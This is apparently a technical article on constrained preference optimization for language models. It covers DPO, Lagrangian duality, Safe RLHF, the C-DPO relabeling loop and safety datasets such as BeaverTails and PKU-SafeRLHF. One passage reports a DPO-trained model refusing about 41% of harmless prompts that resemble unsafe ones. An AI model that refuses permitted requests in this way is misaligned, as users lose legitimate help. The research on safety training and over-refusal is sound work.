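# Constrained preference optimization for language models without online reinforcement learning

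## The constrained training problem and its exact solution

Constrained preference optimization methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harmfulness below a fixed limit. They are used in the last stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text and been fine-tuned on example answers. In this stage, developers adjust the model using human judgments about which of two answers is better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second network learns to score answers as people would, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce answers with high scores.

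A single score works badly when people want two things that conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is harmful, and a refusal leaves the question unanswered. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore scored helpfulness and harm with separate networks and maximized the helpfulness score under a limit on the harm score. This method is online, meaning that the model generates new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. A few months earlier, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had shown that RLHF without a limit does not need this loop, because ordinary supervised training on pairs of answers has the same solution. The offline constrained methods combine the limit from Safe RLHF with the supervised training from DPO, and they share one formula for the best model under a given penalty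 on harm.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model is a policy π(y|x) that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, y_w and y_l, where an annotator judged y_w better than y_l.

To get from verdicts to numbers, these methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

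σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both rewards does not change it.

Standard RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood and then searches for the policy that maximizes

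E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and the responses that π generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more, and the weight β > 0 sets how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

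This problem has an exact solution. Define, for each prompt, the partition function

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

and the policy π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Substituting these into the objective for one prompt turns it into

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at π = π_r. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one.

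As a recipe for training, the formula fails on Z(x), which is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The partition function is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β·log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two policies can compute. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

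L(π) = −E[log σ(β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The quantity β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the log-ratio score of a response, and it stands in for the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Each gradient step makes y_w more probable and y_l less probable, with most weight on pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. The match with RLHF is an idealization because it assumes that the preference pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, that there are enough of them, and that the network is flexible enough to represent π_r.

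In a small example, a prompt has only three possible responses. A is informative and unsafe, with reward 2; B is helpful and safe, with reward 1; and C is a refusal, with reward 0. Let β = 1 and π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying these probabilities by e², e and 1 gives 3.69, 0.82 and 0.20, which sum to Z = 4.71. Dividing by Z gives the optimum (0.784, 0.173, 0.042). The log-ratio scores of the three responses are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z = 1.550, so the differences between scores equal the differences between rewards.

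### A limit on expected cost

Now give every response a second score, its cost c(x,y), which is higher for more harmful responses. In the example A has cost 1, while B and C have cost −1. The constrained problem is to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

where the threshold d is zero unless a developer chooses otherwise. The optimum above breaks this limit, with an expected cost of 0.569.

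A cost limit of zero is meaningful only if the zero point of the cost scale is fixed. Comparisons between responses cannot fix it, because they show only differences in cost. Dai and colleagues set the zero point using separate labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, instead use a relative limit. They require the trained model to improve on π_ref in safety by a chosen margin, so any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out. With a suitable margin, the absolute and relative limits are equivalent.

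The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit by a price:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[c] − d).

The Lagrangian subtracts the multiplier λ ≥ 0 from the objective for each unit of expected cost above d and adds λ for each unit below it. For a given λ, the dual function D(λ) is the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. Any policy that satisfies the constraint has E[c] − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its objective. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best value achievable under the constraint, for every λ ≥ 0. The minimizer of D, λ*, gives the lowest of these bounds. Strong duality means that this bound equals the constrained optimum, so replacing the constraint with a penalty weighted by λ* does not change the optimal value.

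Strong duality holds here because the problem is convex and meets the Slater condition. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities π(y|x), and the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the concavity by showing that the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with negative entries −β/π(y|x). The Slater condition requires at least one policy to satisfy the constraint strictly. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, argue that such a policy is easy to get if usefulness is ignored, since a model can refuse anything that might be unsafe. In the example, a policy that always gives C has expected cost −1, which is one unit under the limit.

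Wachi and colleagues show that λ* is at most the difference in objective between the best constrained policy and the cautious policy, divided by the slack. In the example, always refusing has an objective of −1.609 (no reward, and a KL penalty of log 5) and the best constrained policy has 1.354, so λ* is at most 2.96. If d were −1 instead, there would be no slack. Only policies that never give A would be permitted, and no finite λ would produce one, because A would keep some probability.

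### The tilted policy

For a fixed λ the Lagrangian is the old RLHF objective with r − λc in place of r, plus a constant. The earlier algebra therefore applies unchanged and gives

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β)/Z_λ(x),

with Z_λ(x) as the new partition function. This is the tilted policy. It is the exact maximizer for its λ, and at λ* it solves the constrained problem. Both Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues derive it, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) builds its theory on the same closed form under the name Gibbs policy. The exponential of a sum is a product, so tilting π_ref by the reward first and tilting the result by the cost afterwards leads to the same place, a fact on which Wachi and colleagues base two-step training, first for helpfulness and then, with the resulting model as the new reference policy, for safety.

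The remaining unknown is the λ that minimizes D. Liu and colleagues show that the slope of D at λ is d − E[c], with the expectation taken under π_λ. When the tilted policy's expected cost exceeds d, the slope is negative, so λ should increase. When the expected cost is below d, λ should decrease. At the minimum, either the expected cost equals d or λ is zero, in which case the policy that is optimal without the constraint already satisfies it.

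In the three-response example, B and C have the same cost, so changing λ only moves probability between A and the other two. Before rescaling, A has weight 3.695·e^(−λ), and B and C have a combined weight of 1.015·e^λ. Expected cost is zero when these weights are equal, which gives λ* = 0.646.

| Policy | A (unsafe) | B (helpful, safe) | C (refusal) | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
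| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.300 | 0 |
| λ = 0 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1.742 | 0.569 |
| λ* = 0.646 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.098 | 1.402 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 | 1.198 | −0.340 |
| λ → ∞ | 0 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.803 | −1 |

The dual function D is 1.550 at λ = 0, 1.354 at λ* and 1.416 at λ = 1. The policy at λ* has an expected reward of 1.402 and a KL penalty of 0.047, so its objective is 1.354 (computed before rounding), which is exactly D(λ*).

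The row for λ = 1 shows why a developer cannot just pick a weight that looks reasonable. That policy is well inside the limit but has a lower expected reward than the model before training. Wachi and colleagues warn against this shortcut, which they call the scalarization fallacy. Fixed weights are still useful because they give the same frontier of best trade-offs as explicit limits, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) points out for the wider class of constrained reinforcement learning problems. The policy for λ = 1 solves the constrained problem with d = −0.340.

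At λ*, half of the responses are still unsafe, the same share as under the reference policy. The constraint limits only the average cost, so each A, with a cost of 1, is offset by a B or a C with a cost of −1. Training has only moved probability from refusals to helpful safe answers, which is an improvement but probably not what most people would expect from a "safety constraint".

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter condition, that every response have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible responses. In the example, the strict condition (the last row of the table) lowers the objective from 1.354 to 0.015. Lowering the threshold on the average is a compromise between the two conditions. With d = −0.5, a quarter of the responses would be unsafe and λ* would be 1.195. Dai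 and colleagues also lowered their threshold, from 0 in the first round of training to −3 in the next two. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two methods that change the constraint itself. HC-RLHF replaces the expectation with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

The analysis so far lets π be any probability distribution. A real policy is a neural network, and the problem is not concave in the network's weights. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) leaves that case to future work for this reason. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves in general that strong duality still holds approximately if the network is flexible enough. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which studies models that write database queries, relates the size of the remaining gap to how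 closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. These results give fairly good reason to expect that a good λ exists for large language models, but they do not establish that training with that λ will reach π_λ.

### Safe RLHF, the online method

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran their whole procedure three times, producing Beaver v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model generated several responses to every prompt, and crowdworkers ranked them for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new prompts that made it misbehave.

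The next step is to train two scoring networks, each as large as the language model. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The cost model learns from the harm rankings and the safe and unsafe labels, which set the zero point of its scores.

The policy then trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the model. At each step, the model generates two new responses per prompt, and the reward and cost models score the completed responses. A per-token penalty discourages departure from π_ref. PPO calculates how much better or worse each token did than expected, separately for reward and cost, and updates the weights to increase reward minus λ times cost. Dividing this whole expression by 1 + λ keeps the two losses on a common scale. Training also includes a supervised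 loss on the Alpaca training data.

While this goes on, the multiplier moves too. The algorithm keeps a moving average of the cost scores on the fresh responses and sets

log λ_new = log λ_old + α·λ_old·(average cost − d).

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The step size α was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. Cost above the limit raises λ and cost below it lowers λ, which agrees with the slope of the dual function. But the slope formula is valid only when the policy has reached π_λ for the current λ, and in Safe RLHF it has not, because the policy and λ change at the same time. Huang and colleagues argue that this gives inaccurate slopes and can lead to poor convergence. They add that alternating schemes of this type need not converge even when the problem is convex.

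Safe RLHF does not target quite the same π_λ as the formula because Dai and colleagues apply half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. Combining the two gives a penalty weight of β(1 + λ)/2 on the objective r − λc. This weight equals β at λ = 1, as in the formula, but 2β at λ = 3, so penalizing harm more heavily also keeps the model closer to its starting point. Comparisons between Safe RLHF and an offline method "at the same β" should account for this difference.

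The loop takes a lot of compute because it generates text at every step and uses the policy, a frozen reference, the reward model, the cost model and the value estimates that PPO trains. The DPO loss needs only the policy, the reference and a file of preference pairs.

### What "offline" leaves out

In this literature, a method is offline if its policy update uses a fixed set of responses rather than fresh samples from the model being trained. DPO is offline because its loss uses only the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses already in the data. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, π_ref generates these responses once, and annotators compare them before training begins. When they use a public dataset whose source model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses so that π_ref roughly matches the data.

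The constraint requires further samples, because the expected cost of a policy is an average over its responses. Liu and colleagues train with DPO on a fixed set of 15,000 pairs, but after each round they draw four responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the newly trained model to decide whether to raise or lower λ. Their settings allow for 15 rounds, which would come to 60,000 responses. The model never trains on these responses directly; they affect only λ, which in turn affects the next round's labels. The method thus updates the policy offline but uses online samples to update λ. Huang and colleagues sample only from π_ref, drawing 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts before any training. These samples are enough to find λ because π_λ is a reweighting of π_ref, so averages over π_λ can be computed from samples of π_ref.

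With any offline method, developers need samples from the trained model to know whether it meets the limit. In the example, a dataset can establish that A has a cost of 1 and that B and C each have a cost of −1, but whether the expected cost is 0.569 or 0 depends on how often the trained model gives A.

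## Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A constrained method needs a reward and a cost for every response, and developers learn both from human judgments. Many preference datasets record only which response in each pair is better overall, which is not enough to recover two scores.

In the three-response example, an annotator who weights helpfulness and harm equally compares the responses by r − c, which is 1 for A (informative and unsafe), 2 for B (helpful and safe) and 1 for C (a refusal). This annotator usually prefers B to the other two and is indifferent between A and C. The overall labels would be the same if all three responses were harmless and B were simply the best answer, even though a cost limit matters a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. Overall labels also build in the annotator's trade-off, so a developer cannot later weight harm differently.

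Dai and colleagues also collected overall labels on their first-round responses to see what they would lose by not separating helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 61.65% of the overall labels, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Inspectors who checked a 10% sample approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 compared models trained on each kind of label with Alpaca-7B. The model trained by PPO on overall labels won 65.07% of comparisons on helpfulness and 68.64% on harmlessness. The model trained by Safe RLHF on separate labels won 85.57% and 82.57%. The training algorithms also differ, so separate labeling probably explains only part of the gap.

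### BeaverTails

The same group built BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts come mostly from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. Alpaca-7B wrote several responses to each prompt, and more than 70 crowdworkers with a college-level education labeled the responses in two stages.

Crowdworkers first checked each question and answer together against 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation, drug abuse and self-harm. An answer was labeled safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A dangerous question could still have a safe answer. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. The helpfulness ranking ignored harm, so an accurate recipe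 for methamphetamine counted as helpful.

| Dataset | Safe/unsafe labels | Comparisons | Harm categories | Both comparisons on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,207 | 30,144 | 14 | Yes |
| BeaverTails-330k | 333,963, on 99,734 distinct answers | 361,903 | 14 | Yes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 | 166,800 | 19 | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | None | 118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 for harm | None | No |

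In the larger version of BeaverTails, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers labeled each answer, and they marked 55.36% of answers unsafe. They agreed on 81.68% of the safe and unsafe labels but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing answers is evidently still hard when helpfulness and harmlessness are judged separately, and both rates are close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues measured for overall labels.

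### PKU-SafeRLHF

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) describes a larger successor. Language models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, and three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama, wrote the responses. Twenty-eight full-time annotators labeled the responses with help from GPT-4, which suggested a label and an analysis for each one. The number of harm categories rose to 19, and each unsafe response also has a severity level. Minor harm needs no outside intervention, moderate harm needs a government or professional agency, and severe harm needs a national or international response.

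Each record contains a prompt, two responses, and separate comparisons of the responses for helpfulness and harm. It also includes each response's safe or unsafe label, any harm categories, and the severity. The dataset has overall comparisons too, so researchers can test separate and overall labels on the same responses. Many offline experiments use a smaller edition, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs according to Huang and colleagues.

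Two published records show how the labels can agree or conflict. In one, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A explains how to use an intermediary, while response B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The annotators judged B safer and more helpful. In the other record, the user wants to steal classified information from a government database. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and both have the labels "unsafe" and "severe". The annotators judged A more helpful but B less harmful.

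Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the BeaverTails reward model's helpfulness scores and the safe label. If that also holds between two answers to the same prompt, then in pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the unsafe one should be more helpful about half the time. This rough estimate is for prompts that people wrote to cause trouble. Ordinary requests rarely produce an unsafe answer.

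### HH-RLHF

An older dataset from Anthropic, HH-RLHF, labels helpfulness and harm in separate conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for help or advice and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The version used in *Leftover Lunch* (2023) has about 170,000 conversations in four subsets, one for red-teaming and three for requests for help.

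No pair in HH-RLHF is labeled for both helpfulness and harm. The helpfulness data, used to train a reward model, contain mostly ordinary requests, while the harm data, used to train a cost model, contain mostly attacks. To compute r − λc for any response, a developer must therefore use at least one of these models on a type of prompt that was rare in its training data. Conversations in the harm data also become more extreme as they go on, because the crowdworker chooses the more harmful reply and the conversation continues from there. The Anthropic researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended letting users choose the better reply instead.

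### What comparisons cannot fix

A comparison shows which of two responses is more harmful, but not whether either is acceptable. In the record about the government database, B is the less harmful response, but it still explains how to break in.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator finds y₁ more harmful than y₂ is σ(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)), where c(x,y) is the cost of response y to prompt x. Suppose that c′(x,y) = c(x,y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt. Because f(x) is the same for both responses, it cancels and every probability stays the same. So c and c′ cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons, even though their expected costs differ by the average of f over the prompts.

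In the three-response example, A has cost 1 and B and C each have cost −1, so the predicted chance that an annotator finds A more harmful than B is 88%. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves this prediction unchanged but changes which models meet the limit E[c] ≤ 0. Adding 1 gives costs of 2, 0 and 0, and a model then meets the limit only if it never answers with A. Subtracting 1 from the original costs gives 0, −2 and −2, and even a model that always answers with A meets the limit.

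The tilted policy for a given λ is the same on all three scales. Replacing c by c′ multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, exp(−λf(x)/β), which cancels in normalization. Comparisons are therefore enough to train a policy for any chosen λ. The zero point matters for finding the λ that meets an absolute limit.

### Using safety labels to set the zero

Safe RLHF sets the zero point with the safe and unsafe labels. Let y₊ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₋ the less harmful one. Their labels s₊ and s₋ are +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The cost model minimizes

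L_C = −E[log σ(c(x,y₊) − c(x,y₋))] − E[log σ(s₊·c(x,y₊)) + log σ(s₋·c(x,y₋))].

The first expectation is the usual loss on comparisons. The second contains the sign terms, which penalize negative costs for unsafe responses and positive costs for safe ones. Dai and colleagues interpret each safety label as another comparison between the response and an imaginary borderline response with a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than the borderline one, and a safe response is less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because only its cost enters the loss.

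Under this interpretation, cost is the log-odds that an annotator will call a response unsafe. A cost of 0 means an even chance, a cost of 1 means 73%, and a cost of −3 means 5%. Adding 1 to every cost in the example would now raise the predicted chance of an unsafe label for B from 27% to 50%. If annotators consistently label B safe, that change would fit the labels worse. The costs can still grow in magnitude, however, if a model separates the safe and unsafe training responses perfectly. The sign terms then keep falling as the costs move away from zero, so the size of the costs depends partly on when training stops.

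Comparisons remain useful when safety labels are available, because they rank responses that share a label. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, and used the highest of their probabilities as the cost. The resulting model had a 64.50% win rate against Alpaca-7B on harmlessness, compared with 82.57% when the original cost model was used. Using the average probability instead gave 59.07%. Averaging may have done worse because a response in several harm categories is not necessarily more harmful than a response in one.

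A cost model can rank responses correctly and place the boundary between safe and harmful ones correctly at zero, yet still get the average cost wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that Bradley-Terry cost models tend to underestimate expected cost when a few outcomes are extremely bad. Comparisons contain little information about extreme costs because a cost gap of 5 between two responses already predicts the same verdict 99.3% of the time, so a gap of 50 produces nearly the same data. The sign terms do not help, because a mild insult and instructions for releasing a deadly virus both have the label +1. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF distinguish the two, but the cost loss does not use those levels.

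Li and colleagues change the sign term for unsafe cases from −log σ(c) to −log σ(c − δ), where δ is a positive constant. They prove that, from the same starting point, the new term gives each unsafe case a higher cost at every step of training. This makes the average more cautious, but the size of the correction depends on δ, and a large δ could overstate the cost. Their evidence comes from general reinforcement learning problems, where one failure often leads to others, as when a robot hits an obstacle and then remains in danger. It does not show whether language-model costs have equally extreme values.

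### Using a margin over the reference policy

The relative limit of Huang and colleagues avoids the zero point altogether. In terms of cost, it requires

E_π[c] ≤ E_π_ref[c] − b,

where b is the margin. Adding f(x) to the cost changes both sides equally, so the limit also works with the log-ratio scores of a model trained with DPO on harmlessness comparisons, which differ from the underlying safety scores by an unknown term for each prompt.

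The disadvantage of a margin is that it guarantees only an improvement over the reference policy. In the three-response example, a margin of 0.5 is the same limit as d = −0.5, which leaves a quarter of the responses unsafe. If 90% of the reference policy's responses were unsafe, the expected cost would start at 0.8, and the same margin would lower it to 0.3, with 65% of responses still unsafe. To choose a margin that reaches an absolute level of safety, a developer has to know the reference policy's expected cost on an absolute scale. Comparisons don't provide this, so the developer needs safety labels or some other absolute measurement.

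### The data each method needs

A method needs both labels on the same pair only if it combines them directly. If it first trains a reward model and a cost model, it can train each on a separate dataset, because a trained model can score any response. The scores may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, as with HH-RLHF.

Huang and colleagues offer two versions of their method. MoCAN starts from existing reward and cost models. PeCAN starts from preference pairs and uses them to train one DPO model for helpfulness and another for safety. They describe PeCAN for a dataset that compares every pair on both helpfulness and safety, but each DPO model uses only one of these comparisons. Developers can also substitute existing aligned models whose β is known, so PeCAN does not strictly need pairs with both labels.

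| Method | Helpfulness data | Harm data | Same pairs needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Comparisons | Comparisons and safe/unsafe labels | No |
| Relabeling by r − λc (Liu and colleagues) | Reward model | Cost model | No |
| MoCAN | Reward model | Cost model | No |
| PeCAN | Comparisons or an aligned model | Comparisons or an aligned model | No |
| Two-step training (Wachi and colleagues) | Comparisons | Comparisons | No |
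| Reordering pairs by binary safety labels | Comparisons | Safe/unsafe label on each response | Yes |

Two-step training works well with unrelated datasets, such as the two parts of HH-RLHF, because each step uses one kind of label. Some losses, unlike DPO's, use single responses marked good or bad, so a step with one of these losses doesn't need paired responses. The sign terms in the cost loss also work with unpaired responses.

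### Errors in the labels

The 81.68% agreement on safety labels in BeaverTails gives a rough error rate. If crowdworkers make independent mistakes at the same rate on safe and unsafe responses, each mislabels about 10% of them. Disagreement on comparisons is harder to interpret, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts disagreement whenever two responses have similar scores.

Mistakes in the safety labels can move the zero point. Suppose a cost model learns only from the sign terms and has plenty of data, so its costs equal the log-odds of an unsafe label. If annotators mislabel 10% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones, unsafe responses have cost 2.2 and safe ones −2.2. The average is zero when half the responses are unsafe, as in the three-response example. But if annotators miss 20% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the costs become 1.39 and −2.94. A policy can then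 give unsafe responses 68% of the time and still meet a limit of zero. Adding more labels of the same kind does not correct this, and a developer who looks only at the cost model's average will not notice it.

A margin constraint removes errors that shift all costs for a prompt equally, but not errors in the differences between responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, if their method finds the exact optimum for the estimated scores, it misses the true margin by at most an amount proportional to the typical error in those differences. Instructions to annotators can cause such errors, as can careless annotators. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless replies to evasive ones. The researchers suspect this change lowered the scores of an earlier model they had trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

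Some experiments replace human labels with a model's scores. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) trains models for several objectives at once. Its synthetic experiments relabel 10,000 BeaverTails pairs with the released reward and cost models, then evaluate the trained policies with the same models. This makes the evaluation consistent, but it cannot show what happens when the labels contain human errors.

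AI judges can also label responses directly. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report 82.3% agreement between GPT-4 and crowdworkers, close to the 83.8% between crowdworkers and researchers. The annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions while they worked, so these figures may overstate independent agreement.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites more troubling results from earlier work. Schwinn and colleagues found that AI judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on red-teaming material that differs from what the judges were built for. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same scores when asked again but were strongly biased by the order of the responses, an error that repeating a judgment would not reveal.

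Lyu and Rahmani's own method gives the language model a smaller role. The model answers fixed questions, such as whether a prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether a response is mainly a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is better. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored answers, though the label is still wrong if the model misread the prompt. When a user asks for instructions on a sensitive topic, the rules also give the verdict "harmful compliance" to any informative response that is not a refusal, even if it offers a safe alternative.

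They trained a model with DPO on 465 of these pairs, using five random seeds. On average, the model refused 84.98% of toxic prompts and 40.82% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. The fixed ranking combines helpfulness and harm, so the pairs have the same limitation as any overall label. The stored verdicts could provide a separate safe or unsafe label for each response, with "harmful compliance" as the unsafe class.

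## Relabeling preference pairs by reward minus weighted cost

For a fixed λ, the tilted policy π_λ is the ordinary RLHF optimum for the score r − λc. DPO can therefore produce it with an unchanged loss, as long as the preference labels reflect r − λc. BeaverTails instead labels helpfulness and harm separately, so Liu and colleagues relabel the pairs using a reward model and a cost model. Their method, Constrained DPO (C-DPO), repeats the relabeling and training for successive values of λ, using the cost of each trained model to choose the next value.

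### The C-DPO loop

C-DPO starts from π_ref, a file of response pairs, the two scoring models and an initial λ.

1. Score both responses in every pair for reward and cost. The responses never change, so this happens only once.
2. Compute r − λc for each response and draw a new winner. Response y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ((r₁ − λc₁) − (r₂ − λc₂)).
3. Train a policy on the new pairs with the DPO loss.
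4. Sample responses from the trained policy and average their costs to estimate E[c].
5. Replace λ with λ + α·(E[c] − d), where α is a step size, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the model with the highest average reward among those with an average cost below d. This choice ignores the KL penalty, so a model is not penalized for being far from π_ref.

Liu and colleagues prove that DPO gives π_λ when trained on enough relabeled pairs. The proof is the same as for ordinary DPO, with r − λc in place of r. Because the labels were generated from r − λc, no other score can fit them better.

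Step 5 updates λ by gradient descent on the dual function D(λ), subtracting α times the slope d − E[c]. This slope is the derivative of the Lagrangian's term −λ·(E[c] − d) with respect to λ, with the policy held fixed. Changing λ also changes the best policy π_λ, but that change has no first-order effect on D because π_λ already maximizes the Lagrangian.

In the three-response example, the tilted policy at λ = 0.5 gives A (informative and unsafe) 57% of the time and has an expected cost of 0.145. With a step size of 0.04, one update would raise λ only to 0.506, well short of λ* = 0.646. Liu and colleagues use the same step size, but their costs are much larger in magnitude. Their model trained at λ = 1 has an average cost of −9.47, which would lower λ by 0.38 in one update.

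### Drawing the winner at random or taking the higher score

In the example, the scores r − λc are 2 − λ for A, 1 + λ for B (helpful and safe) and λ for C (a refusal). A scores higher than B when λ is below 0.5 and lower when λ is above 0.5. The order of A and C changes at λ = 1, while B always scores one point more than C. At λ*, the scores are 1.354 for A, 1.646 for B and 0.646 for C.

| Pair | Score difference at λ* | First response wins, random draw | First response wins, higher score taken |
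|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.29 | 43% | 0% |
| A, C | 0.71 | 67% | 100% |
| B, C | 1.00 | 73% | 100% |

It may look wasteful to let A win 43% of the time when B has the better score. But these upsets tell DPO how much better B is. Suppose the training data contain many copies of the pair A, B, and B wins a share p of them. Let m be B's log-ratio score minus A's. The average DPO loss on these copies is

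−p·log σ(m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−m),

and its slope in m is σ(m) − p. The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p. With random draws p is 0.57, which gives m = 0.29, exactly the difference in r − λc. Doing the same for the other pairs gives the tilted policy at λ*, with an expected cost of zero.

If B always wins, p is 1 and the slope σ(m) − 1 is negative for every m, so the loss keeps falling as m grows. Continued training therefore moves the policy toward always giving B, and the expected cost approaches −1 instead of 0. The labels depend only on which score is higher, so a lead of 0.29 has the same effect as a lead of 29. The KL weight β also stops mattering, because no finite m is optimal at any β. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that a collapsed policy does not reflect minority preferences.

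Always labeling the higher-scoring response as preferred also changes the λ that the loop settles near. A fully trained policy has a cost of 1 for any λ below 0.5, where A outscores both other responses, and a cost of −1 for any λ above 0.5, where B does. No λ gives a cost of zero, and the updates keep λ near 0.5 instead of 0.646. In a large dataset, each pair changes order at its own λ, the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost, so the average cost can change gradually as λ increases. The λ at which the average cost reaches zero may still differ from λ*.

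The implementation picks the higher-scoring response as the winner. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues call random draws the ideal and say they simplified the step to save computation. Their proof therefore does not cover the models they trained. The simplification also saves little, since one random draw per pair takes almost no computation once the scores are stored. A developer can avoid random draws altogether by computing p from the scores and using the two-term loss above. Huang and colleagues, who also relabel pairs by a combined score, draw the winners at random.

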